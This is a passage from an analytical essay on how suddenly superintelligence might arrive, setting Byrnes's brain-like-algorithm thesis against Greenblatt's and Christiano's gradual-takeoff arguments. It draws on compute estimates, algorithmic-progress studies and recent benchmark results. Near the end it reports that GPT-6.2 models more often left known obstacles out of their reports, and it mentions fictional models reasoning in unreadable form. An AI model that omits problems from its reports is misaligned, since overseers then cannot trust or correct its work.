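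If the brain's algorithm is a large collection of specialised tricks, the estimate of zero to thirty person-years is wrong, and so is his answer about the missing bottleneck. The estimate of computing power could still be right, because a complicated program can run on a small machine. In that case, AI would need little computing power but would improve over many years, giving people plenty of mediocre versions to study. Much the same would happen if developers found a way to add a lot of imitative learning to an early brain-like system, as Greenblatt expects them to. The system would become useful sooner, and the gap between that point and superintelligence would be larger.

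If the hardware estimate were wrong and the first working version needed a data centre, only a few organisations could build it. Its developers would need investors and probably customers, which would weaken the case against early deployment. The research could still take thirty person-years or less, so the takeoff could be just as sudden, but it would happen inside a large company.

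## The case for a gradual arrival on large computer clusters

### A worse version comes first

It is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Christiano (2018) applied this to AI in *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly less capable one, and that this earlier AI will already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the later one would bring. He published the essay before LLMs had any part in the debate, and the argument does not depend on how the AI works, so if it holds at all, it should hold for a brain-like learner.

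Christiano also proposed a test by which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with a recent rate of roughly 3 per cent, at which output doubles in 23 years. He expects very powerful AI to bring growth of perhaps 50 per cent a year some years before incredibly powerful AI arrives. AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, lists this test beside Bostrom's categories, under which Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be moderate.

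Even a gradual takeoff could be frightening to live through. In a model built by the forecaster Tom Davidson, AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where each millimetre of the slope is only a little lower than the last.

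Christiano and Yudkowsky debated these questions at length in late 2021. Yudkowsky disliked Christiano's remark that a slower takeoff means faster progress. Christiano meant that AI would have large effects earlier relative to superintelligence, but Yudkowsky pointed out that people with Christiano's view usually expect those effects later relative to the present. Another problem is that AI could improve visibly for years while regulation and slow adoption kept output from doubling, and the takeoff would then count as sudden under the economic test. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander's summary of the debate, reports that Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

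Byrnes accepts that worse versions will come first, but denies that anyone will have a use for them while LLMs do the same work better. Christiano's general argument doesn't settle that point, because it doesn't account for what the worse versions have to compete with.

### Greenblatt's reply to Byrnes

In comments under *Foom & Doom 1* in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research wrote that he expects the first useful version of a new kind of AI to be very inefficient. To match top experts, it might need a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime of learning, though it would beat people at some specific tasks before then. He expects researchers to need a while to make the algorithm as efficient as the brain. He thinks somebody with a much bigger cluster will train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can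 train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

A thousandfold gap would move the work into a data centre. According to the same discussion, a human lifetime of learning takes roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would have cost about $200,000 in 2025. A thousand times as much is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or $200 million. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, does perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. A group with 32 of them would need more than 700 years for one such run, while a company with 100,000 would need about three months. Byrnes expects training to take a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which the group with 32 chips could do in 18 days.

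Greenblatt expects the gap partly because he doesn't think a simple core implies quick development. A thirty-page guide could explain most of what makes modern LLMs work, yet developing them took many years of research. The brain also looks much more complicated to him than an LLM. It might be enough for researchers to understand the brain in outline and get the details from the neuroscience literature, but he thinks this is unlikely, especially before AI can do the research. In the meantime, progress might depend on how quickly companies could gather chips or the world could manufacture them.

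He also expects developers to combine the new method with existing ones. They could attach an early version to an LLM, or change the brain's algorithm to make more use of imitation than people do. He suggests that human brains might perform better if they could do 10²⁶ FLOP of imitation on the best data. Either way, the new method would become useful sooner and at a lower level of ability, and its progress might become part of the existing trend.

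Byrnes answers by imagining that an engineer installs a module in Alice's brain that makes her repeat Bob's words by reflex whenever the situation in which he said them recurs. Byrnes thinks this would hinder her learning. Predicting Bob would help her, but a brain-like learner could do that anyway. He concludes that a system that uses imitation will be no better than an LLM and probably worse. Such a system wouldn't contradict his forecast, which is only that little work separates the first results LLMs can't match from superintelligence.

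Greenblatt replied that this misdescribes imitation even in LLMs, which get better at many other things by learning from random code repositories. Developers only need some way to get value from the data, even if the algorithm can't use imitation unmodified. Byrnes's example seems weakest here because he imagines a reflex that stays switched on, whereas a developer could start the learner with imitation and then let it learn from its own experience. It is unknown whether this would work for a brain-like algorithm, because nobody has the algorithm.

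Byrnes is also sceptical about adding parts of the brain's design to LLMs. He believes that the cortex is the important part, and that the other ingredients, such as learning from temporal-difference errors, are either irrelevant to LLMs or already familiar to their developers.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt put numbers on several possibilities, each with conditions that matter as much as the number.

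| Event | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A small team with less computing power than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligence in under two weeks | No larger group has built powerful AI first, and other groups are not deliberately holding back | about 3% |
| A new paradigm or algorithmic advance produces a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress | Before AI can fully automate AI research | about 10% |
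| The same jump | At any time before extreme superintelligence | about 20% |
| LLMs, including reinforcement learning on top of them, are the key paradigm for AGI or for fully automated AI research | AGI arrives before 2035 | about 65% |

He held all of these estimates loosely. He said he would go slightly above 3 per cent in a real forecast, in deference to people who find the scenario more likely. He found it hard to imagine moving the 65 per cent estimate above 90 or below 30. He thought it much less likely, perhaps 30 per cent, that developers would reach superintelligence basically by scaling LLMs. The estimates date from mid-2025 and do not reflect developments in LLMs since then.

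The 3 per cent is a poor measure of how far Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree. Byrnes allows up to two years from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence, so a team that took eighteen months would confirm his scenario but not count towards Greenblatt's figure. The 10 per cent is a better measure. Greenblatt equates the two years of progress with perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute (the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms). He thinks people in AI safety somewhat underrate this possibility.

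Greenblatt expects takeoff to last about six months to a few years, depending on what one counts, with some chance of a decade. The short end of that range is well within Byrnes's two years. The larger difference is that Greenblatt expects the change to happen on large clusters, at companies whose earlier systems are already doing valuable work.

Greenblatt also thinks the record so far counts slightly against a sudden takeoff. AI has already attracted huge investment. A gradual view predicts this would happen before superintelligence, while a sudden view makes almost no prediction about it. He treats this as evidence of about two to one for the gradual view. Someone who had put the chance of a sudden takeoff at 90 per cent (odds of nine to one) should therefore lower it to 82 per cent (4.5 to one). Byrnes would hardly need to lower his estimate, because he attributes the investment to LLMs,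 which he regards as a different technology.

### An argument from evolution

Another commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* supported Greenblatt with an argument from evolution. The commenter argued that evolution searches locally, keeping small changes that help, so the brain algorithm it found must consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. A partial copy should therefore work to some degree. The exception would be an algorithm simple enough for evolution to find in about one step, which the commenter thought implausible.

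The commenter supposed that the brain contains 20 innovations, a number invented for the example. The genome has plenty of room for 20, and the six layers of the cortex could plausibly account for at least six. If each one is hard to discover, researchers might find several, build something recognisable as early AGI, and then face years of work on the rest. That early AGI might be extremely expensive to run, or about as capable as an unskilled person. The missing innovations would then be the bottleneck that Byrnes said he couldn't think of.

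The commenter pointed out, against this argument, that one innovation might provide most of the value even if each step leading up to it was slightly useful. A further reply in the thread noted that engineers need not follow evolution's order. People developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in. Rats may also already have every fundamental insight. Much of later evolution may have gone into supplying larger brains with blood and protecting them from cancer, and a programmer can avoid those problems because enlarging a network only takes changing one number.

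Byrnes replied that the argument doesn't affect his claim. He agrees that brain-like AI will work worse before it works better. If essential parts are missing, he says, the system will do nothing that LLMs can't, so it will still be below the threshold for being impressive.

This reply seems right. Local search guarantees that each innovation helped some animal that already had the earlier ones, but an improvement that helps a fish find food has little bearing on whether a company would pay for the result when it could buy an LLM. Still, much depends on where the threshold falls. If researchers need 19 of the 20 innovations to surpass LLMs at anything important, Byrnes's zero to thirty person-years is plausible, but if they need only 12, eight hard discoveries remain after that point. Neither Byrnes nor the commenter has independent evidence about how many are needed.

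### AlphaGo Zero and the width of the human range

The commenter had another suggestion, that the range of human ability may be wide enough to keep any learner busy for some time. Board games allow at least a rough measurement. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, learned entirely by playing against itself, and DeepMind published its strength over the course of training. The scale was Elo, a rating system in which the difference d between two players predicts the stronger one's average score:

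expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, the program rose from about 2,400 points to about 4,000. Greenblatt reads this as a rise from around the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best. A gap of 1,600 points means that the later version should lose about one game in 10,000 to the earlier one.

Greenblatt converted the curve into human terms, measuring skill in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread in a population. The calculation goes roughly like this:

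1. If the hardware ran at a constant speed, 40 hours of training used 40/15, or about 2.7 times, as much computation as 15 hours.
2. Suppose there are 100,000 Go players and their skill follows a bell curve. The thousandth-best is in the top 1 per cent, about 2.3 standard deviations above average. The best is about 4.3 above average, so the program climbed about 1.9.
3. A factor of 2.7 is 0.43 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. Dividing 1.9 by 0.43 gives about 4.5 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. With a million players, the result is about 3.9.

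He took 4 as the upper end and 2 as the lower. Progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, partly because developers shrink the learning steps towards the end and partly because the network may be the wrong size for the amount of training. The final AlphaGo Zero used a larger network and seems to have needed more compute to reach the same two ratings. He also guessed from circumstantial evidence that the original AlphaGo, which began by imitating human games, crossed the human range much more slowly.

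For AI in general he expects less, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase at the point where AI matches top humans. He develops the idea in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, which he calls more speculative and confusing than his usual posts. His estimate for LLMs in 2025 was about 1, though he could easily imagine it rising to between 4 and 6. The choice makes an enormous difference. Take a system that starts at the level of a skilled human, 2 standard deviations above the median, and has to reach 7.5, which Greenblatt counts as strongly superhuman:

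| Standard deviations gained per tenfold compute | Extra compute needed for the climb |
|---|---|
| 6 | 8 times |
| 4 | 24 times |
| 2 | 560 times |
| 1.2 | 38,000 times |
| 1 | 320,000 times |

Greenblatt's summary for Go was 30 to 300 times, which he described as very small in some ways and not that small in others. How hard such an increase is to achieve depends on the starting point. A group whose program reaches skilled human level on one gaming card can probably find 24 cards, but a company that has just spent $200 million would need nearly $5 billion for the same 24-fold increase. The Go curve therefore can't settle the disagreement between Byrnes and Greenblatt without an estimate of how much computation the first capable system uses.

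The curve also leaves out the research that came before the run. Chess and Go programs took decades to cross the human range. Mac Hack played in chess tournaments against people in 1967, and Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Go programs improved for decades but didn't threaten the best professionals until AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in 2016. Greenblatt adds that imitation and human rules of thumb had already produced Go programs that weren't that much worse than people.

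Byrnes thinks Go fits his picture, though imperfectly. In his analogy, LLMs correspond to the older Go programs, which were already in the human range in many respects, and the new paradigm corresponds to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that this would imply LLMs automating a substantial part of human work first. A new method would then overtake the best humans within a year or two, which is sudden, but it would use vast computational resources.

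The history of Go also supports Greenblatt's expectation that developers will use imitation first because it gives them results earlier. DeepMind first built a program that learned from human games and used it to beat a champion. The version that learned from scratch was stronger, but it came the following year.

### Where the efficiency of language models came from

When Greenblatt predicted years of work on efficiency, Byrnes asked what people were doing differently from 2019 that let them get the same results from LLMs with less computation. Greenblatt answered that much of it was proprietary and that nobody understood it very well. Researchers now understand more of it, and their findings support the idea of many small improvements less than either man might have guessed.

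The standard estimate came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. It used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, and found that the computation required for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a wide 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22 months. The central estimate amounts to about a 22,000-fold reduction over the whole period. The March 2024 version of the paper credited about a fifth of this, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs.

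Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the factor of 22,000 experimentally. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from an LSTM (an older type of network that processes text in sequence), reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate results gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances from other studies for better data and untested techniques, the total stayed under 100.

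The team found most of the rest by asking how the gain changes with scale. Let f(C) be the gain from a new method when the old one uses C operations, so that the new one needs only C/f(C) to match it. Earlier estimates had treated f as a constant. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at a low standard of accuracy to 29 times at a higher one. Extending the curves to the computing budgets of 2023, they arrived at this breakdown:

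| Source of the gain | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between network size and amount of text | 3.7 times |
| All improvements whose effect doesn't depend on scale | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two rows account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. For small training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total improvement might be only 20-fold, which is less than hardware improved over a comparable period. But the experiments used tiny models, so the extrapolation is long. The result is also sensitive to the slope measured for LSTMs, and the study stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of LLM training.

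*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), by Byrnes, draws heavily on this work. He guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and the corrected balance between model size and amount of training text, have made training at most about ten times as efficient. He allows a factor of 3 for networks that activate only some of their parts for each word, 1.5 for the smaller changes that Gundlach's team studied, and 2 for tricks the team left out, which multiply to 9. His first version put the figure at 3 to 5, but he raised it after readers objected. One reader gave a long list of techniques from recent Chinese models that the team's experiments hadn't covered.

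Byrnes puts the remaining progress into other categories, such as methods for handling long texts, software tuned to particular chips, and better data. Tuning can make a careless first attempt much more efficient, but the gains are limited because no program can use more than 100 per cent of a chip. On data, he follows Beren Millidge, whose *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that forecasters credit algorithms with much progress that came from better training text. Millidge bases this on experience and doesn't give detailed evidence. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by the 2024 estimate's first author, moves some way towards the same view. It calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer, since the term also covers improvements in data.

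Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small model by the programmer Andrej Karpathy that matches the 2019 language model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000. Seven years later, training nanochat costs $73, nearly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from the learning algorithm, 2.5 from tuning and 8 from data. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit the total, so the check shows only that his account is possible.

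### From language models to a different algorithm

Byrnes was interested in the history of LLMs because it bears on an older disagreement. One school, which he loosely associates with Christiano, thinks that people who attempt something in machine learning soon get close to the best that their data and hardware allow. The other expects a very large number of improvements that take thousands of person-years to discover and together yield orders-of-magnitude gains. If the first school is right, a new paradigm should mature quickly. Byrnes argues that the history of LLMs supports the first school, though he calls the evidence weak. He expects a brain-like learner to mature even faster than LLMs did.

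Christiano and Byrnes both think that little research is needed once the hardware is available, but they disagree about takeoff. Christiano wrote in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, data and other technology of 2017, could plausibly have come close to the state of the art in three years. That is 60 person-years, not far above Byrnes's upper limit. If software is always close to the limit set by hardware, then progress is gradual because hardware improves gradually. Byrnes avoids this conclusion only because he thinks the hardware for a brain-like learner is already more than sufficient.

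The rate of progress in LLMs is also hard to apply to Greenblatt's thousandfold gap, because the published estimates measure different things. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were becoming four times as efficient each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that part of this is double counting. If a company buys more chips, sees their utilisation drop from 60 to 40 per cent and then restores it, engineers may record a gain of 1.5 times even though utilisation has only returned to its earlier level. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Its forecast is a fall of about 20 times over the next year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. A critic replied under the post that a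 few unusually inefficient models, such as Grok 3, were driving the result.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Time to gain 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, core learning algorithm only | 1.3 times | 26 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | 9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 7 years |
| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 5 years |
| MIRI, cost of catching up | 20 times | 2.3 years |

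Byrnes's own figure gives the longest wait. He would answer that there will be no thousandfold gap to close, since researchers will get near the limit early on. But a tenfold gain in eight years could equally mean that LLM researchers have found nearly every improvement or that more exist but are very hard to discover. Byrnes believes that a vastly more efficient way to learn exists and that thousands of capable people have missed it, so he can take the slow progress as a sign of a ceiling only within the LLM paradigm. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* is also cautious about forecasting from this history, and treats it as part of a plausible argument either for or against an explosion driven by software alone. None of the studies counts person-years, the unit Byrnes uses in his claim.

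The transformer is the closest precedent for what he expects, because that single idea was worth more than all the refinements around it. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress comes in rarer and larger steps than the smooth trends suggest. But the transformer's advantage was modest at small scale and became enormous only as companies spent more on computation, so the largest companies gained the most. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that an important improvement can look unimpressive in a small experiment, and might even make results worse. If the brain's algorithm behaved this way, researchers with toy models could find it without recognizing its importance, and the first to recognize it would be those who could afford to try it on a large cluster.

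## The case that language models get there first

Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about what will happen once somebody has found a new learning algorithm. LLMs might make the search for one unnecessary by becoming AGI themselves, after more training and with better software around them. They might also do the research that produces whatever replaces them. Greenblatt's 65 per cent covers both possibilities, but either could happen without the other. An LLM that could run any business might never improve on its own design, while one that couldn't run a shop might still find the missing algorithm after a million experiments with toy networks.

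### From automated research to superintelligence

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes month by month how LLMs could become superintelligent. A fictional company called OpenBrain trains its models above all to speed up AI research. The models overtake the best human programmers in early 2027 and the best human researchers later that year, and superintelligence arrives before the year ends. By then the systems differ a good deal from the LLMs of 2025. They keep learning after release and reason partly in strings of numbers that nobody can read as text. The story treats these changes as improvements that the AI researchers make along the way, so it contains a little of both claims.

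The language-model story needs millions of person-years of research, compared with zero to thirty in the story Byrnes tells in *Foom & Doom 1*. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) shows how AIs might do that research. It estimates that the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the stock of chips available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. If both trends last until AIs can do a researcher's job, the number of AI researchers will grow 25-fold a year, compared with about 4 per cent for human research effort.

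Write E₀ for the initial workforce and g for its yearly growth factor. The research done after T years is then

E₀(gᵀ − 1) / ln g

A workforce that starts at the equivalent of 10,000 researchers and grows 25-fold a year completes a million person-years of work in about 1.8 years, compared with about 41 years at 4 per cent annual growth. The calculation assumes that AI labour can simply be added up and that research consists only of thinking. Experiments on AI also need chips, and the AI researchers would be using many of them. Forethought also expects growth in the inputs to slow. It thinks the largest training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before they reach power and other limits, and that better algorithms might add another factor of 1,000. Spread over a decade, those gains come to about fivefold a year, compared with more than tenfold at the time of writing.

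All this depends on LLMs becoming excellent researchers while they are still recognisably LLMs, which is what Byrnes denies.

### What the results of 2026 measured

Byrnes predicted in 2025 that LLMs would never pass his test of building a billion-dollar company unaided, or carry out comparable projects. If people were like current AIs, he wrote, they could do some narrow parts of running a company, but angels would have to keep stepping in to assign the tasks and hold the project together. The results of 2026 bear on his prediction only to the extent that the systems worked without humans filling that role.

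ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to a test of learning something new. It consists of simple two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then plan a solution. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent when connected to the games through the standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories so that it can continue from them.

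| Reasoning effort | Standard: score and cost | Provider Adapter: score and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard software, extra reasoning raised Astra's score by more than half and lowered the cost because Astra needed fewer moves. When its earlier reasoning was preserved, Astra solved nearly everything at any of these effort levels, so most of its failures seem to have come from losing that reasoning. OpenAI had already noticed this with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model on the official table got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

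The help in both cases was software, and no person explained the games. ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, and that it wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as compact logical rules in its own shorthand. It had built a small world model, which is much of what Byrnes expects a brain-like learner to do. But the games are tiny compared with a profession or a market. A model's parameters also stay fixed while it plays, so everything Astra learned about a game was in its notes and preserved reasoning. The result refutes the claim that LLMs can't learn anything new from experience, but it doesn't show how far they can get in months of work on a hard subject.

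Office work is closer to running a company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. Sol had scored 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they imply that Astra fails more than a quarter of the tasks. A project that needed ten such tasks in a row would succeed 4 per cent of the time if the chances were independent and no task could be retried. Real projects do allow retries, so success depends heavily on whether a system detects its own mistakes.

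The most striking result is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Byrnes had used in 2025 to show that a problem can stay unsolved despite a large reward. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed the proof with the company's LLM, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. It consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof a day later, after running it through several independent checking programs.

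Claude had a good deal of help. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. He wrote that near the end it "far outpaced" him. In Byrnes's comparison, Alpöge was the angel who chose the direction. That is a much smaller role than people had in earlier computer-assisted proofs, where they devised the argument and the machine checked cases. But choosing an approach is also the part of research that Byrnes thinks LLMs are worst at, and we can't tell from a single success how often the same method fails.

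### The imitation ceiling

Before the Riemann proof, Byrnes (2026) argued in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* that LLMs still get almost all of their concepts and methods from human text, contrary to the common belief that reinforcement learning had changed what LLMs are. He grants that companies use reinforcement learning because it works, but claims that it mostly adjusts how LLMs use those concepts and methods.

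His main theoretical argument is that reinforcement learning gives a network much less information than pretraining does. In pretraining, the network learns from every word fragment. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, as *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains, a model may write thousands or even millions of fragments before it receives a single bit of information, which is whether its answer was right or wrong. Byrnes concludes that if reinforcement learning took up half of the training compute, it might supply only 0.01 per cent of the information.

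A reader asked why companies would spend a fifth or more of their compute on reinforcement learning if it contributes so little. Another answered that pretraining has reached steeply diminishing returns, since ten times the compute removes only about 11 per cent of the remaining avoidable error. Byrnes agreed that companies care very much about the small change reinforcement learning makes. He also corrected a heading, which had originally said that reinforcement learning contributes less to LLM capabilities, to say only that it provides less information. The correction weakens the argument as a forecast, because a small amount of information can matter more than a large body of facts.

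An example from Byrnes shows how much reinforcement learning can improve a language model's results. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 10 per cent of the time will solve it once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises the figure to 95 per cent, the model will succeed 36 per cent of the time. Byrnes uses the example to argue that reinforcement learning has not found a new route to the solution, and he seems right on that narrow point. But the training still makes the model far more useful to someone who wants the problem solved.

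Byrnes also points to the text that LLMs write while they reason. Reinforcement learning rewards the answer and does nothing to keep the reasoning readable, so he would expect gibberish if it had transformed these models, but the text is mostly readable. A critic replied that chess players and mathematicians also have insights they can't at first put into words, and then write them up in ordinary language, so readable reasoning can accompany new ways of thinking. Byrnes accepted that some of this may happen. But he described a teenager who becomes an expert in number theory, and whose notes years later would be incomprehensible to her younger self. He sees no change of that size between LLMs before and after reinforcement learning.

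The experiments Byrnes cites are less decisive. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that when a model trained with reinforcement learning could solve a problem, the same model without that training usually could too, given about a thousand tries. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, reported problems that the model never solved without reinforcement learning. Byrnes doubts that they proved their case, and warns that all the work on this question used older, openly available models, not the strongest commercial ones.

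Byrnes therefore expects LLMs to do best where people have left plenty of examples and a program can also check the results, as in software debugging. Many researchers think checkable results are enough, and that LLMs will eventually master any field that has them, however far it is from anything people have thought about. Byrnes considers this an open question and knew of no demonstration when he wrote. AlphaZero did something similar in chess and Go, where it surpassed centuries of human knowledge within days. The equivalent in mathematics would be to start without number theory and reach today's research frontier, which took people about 200 years. LLMs instead learn from what those people wrote and then add to it.

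Additions can be large, however. Byrnes described the LLM results he had seen by then as small increments, which mathematicians could understand quickly because they already had the necessary concepts. The Riemann proof may not fit this description. Fields Medalist James Maynard has said that no human yet fully understands it, according to IBTimes Australia. If it contains new concepts that take mathematicians years to learn, Byrnes will have been wrong about what imitation plus a little reinforcement learning can produce. If it is an immense calculation in familiar terms, his description will still apply, except that the increment will not be small.

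Readers of Byrnes's post also disagreed about what will happen when human text runs short. One expected developers to replace it with practice tasks and machine-written text, so that computing power would again limit progress. He said this is why the *AI 2027* group's forecasting model uses effective compute as its key input. Another argued that if LLMs owe their abilities mostly to imitation, as Byrnes believes, they will eventually improve only as fast as people produce new work worth imitating.

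None of this has changed Byrnes's forecast. In a comment under the post, he repeated that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that LLMs can't, "not now and not ever". He said he was stating an opinion without defending it, and that he found it hard to turn into predictions about particular tasks. He is confident that LLMs won't invent science and technology centuries ahead of ours and settle the galaxy. He leans towards thinking that they couldn't wipe out humanity either, but is less sure.

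Predictions like these are too remote to be very useful as tests. The billion-dollar company is a better test, and an earlier sign would be an LLM that worked for months on an unfamiliar subject, without a person choosing the approach, and produced ideas that experts had to study. That would be strong evidence against Byrnes's view. People who expect LLMs to become AGI should lose confidence if the models keep breaking records on checkable problems while long projects still need a person to set the direction and catch the errors. So far both are true to some extent, since models keep breaking records and Alpöge chose the approach.

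### Automated research and the next algorithm

LLMs could fall short of AGI and still discover the algorithm that Byrnes is worried about. Byrnes doubts that they will, because he expects them to help only as research tools, like search engines and the programming library PyTorch, and not to become autonomous researchers. He also replies that it might not matter to him, since he sees a world with LLMs and no brain-like AI as the lesser problem, and most safety researchers are already working on it.

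His comparison with search engines is now less convincing, since nobody would say that a search engine outpaced its user near the end of a proof. OpenAI has also begun to classify its products as a help in AI research itself. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026 and quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first publicly released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. This is the developer's judgement of its own product. In 2025 OpenAI defined "High" as helping each of its researchers about as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, and reserved a higher level, "Critical", for fully automated AI research.

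A useful assistant doesn't amount to a self-sustaining loop. Suppose AIs did all the research, on a fixed number of chips. Each time they doubled the efficiency of their own software, twice as many of them could run. But the next doubling would probably be harder to find. If each doubling takes b times as much research as the last, then

time for the next doubling = (b / 2) × time for the last one

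If the first doubling takes eight months, the pace Ho and colleagues measured for language models up to 2023, and b is 1.6, the next two take 6.4 and 5.1 months. An endless series of doublings would then fit into 40 months, if nothing physical stopped it. If b is 2.5, the next two take 10 and 12.5 months, and the tenth takes five years. Neither OpenAI's threshold, which measures how much a model helps people, nor the studies of past progress give a value for b.

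As long as people do part of the research, they limit its pace. If they have to do a tenth of it, research can't go more than ten times as fast, however quickly AIs do the rest. LLMs still depend heavily on human labour. Byrnes cites a claim that each large developer spends $10 billion to $15 billion a year on data, broadly defined to include practice environments for reinforcement learning. One of his readers thinks the laboratories have in effect employed around 100,000 people of graduate-student ability to give their models feedback. OpenAI also found the GPT-6.2 models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, which would be a serious fault in a research assistant. Someone has to check the models' work, and that gets harder as they do more of it.

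A search for a brain-like algorithm might nevertheless suit LLMs unusually well. If Byrnes is right about the hardware, each experiment needs little compute, and LLM agents could run thousands on a small fraction of a large laboratory's equipment. Forethought expects automated research to speed up most in fields that need only reasoning and simulation, such as computer science. But it is hard to know which failed experiments are promising. A program can check a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis against its exact statement, whereas a partly correct theory of the cortex may produce only another unimpressive toy model. The reasons Byrnes gives for why people have overlooked the algorithm could also lead LLMs trained on those people's papers to overlook it.

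If LLM agents do find the new algorithm, they will most likely be working for a large company, because large companies have the strongest models and the most chips. The discovery would then not come from the small group Byrnes imagines, and his guess of 5 to 25 years would no longer apply, since it assumed that people would do most of the searching. His estimates of the algorithm's efficiency and of the work needed to finish it could still be correct. The arrival might even be more sudden. On his figures, a group with ten data-centre chips could run perhaps a few dozen minds of human ability and speed, while a company with 100,000 chips could run at least 100,000 such minds as soon as training had finished. The company would also recognise what it had, because it had watched LLMs become valuable, and it could set its existing AI researchers to work on the remaining improvements that same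 day.

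## Whether the brain contains a simple undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes's estimate of zero to thirty person-years depends on his claim in *Foom & Doom 1* that the cortex is a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings, and that this algorithm is the main source of human intelligence. Parts of the claim could be true without the rest. The cortex might learn from scratch but follow different rules in different areas. It might also follow a single rule that engineers already use, in which case there would be nothing left to discover.

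### One circuit in every area

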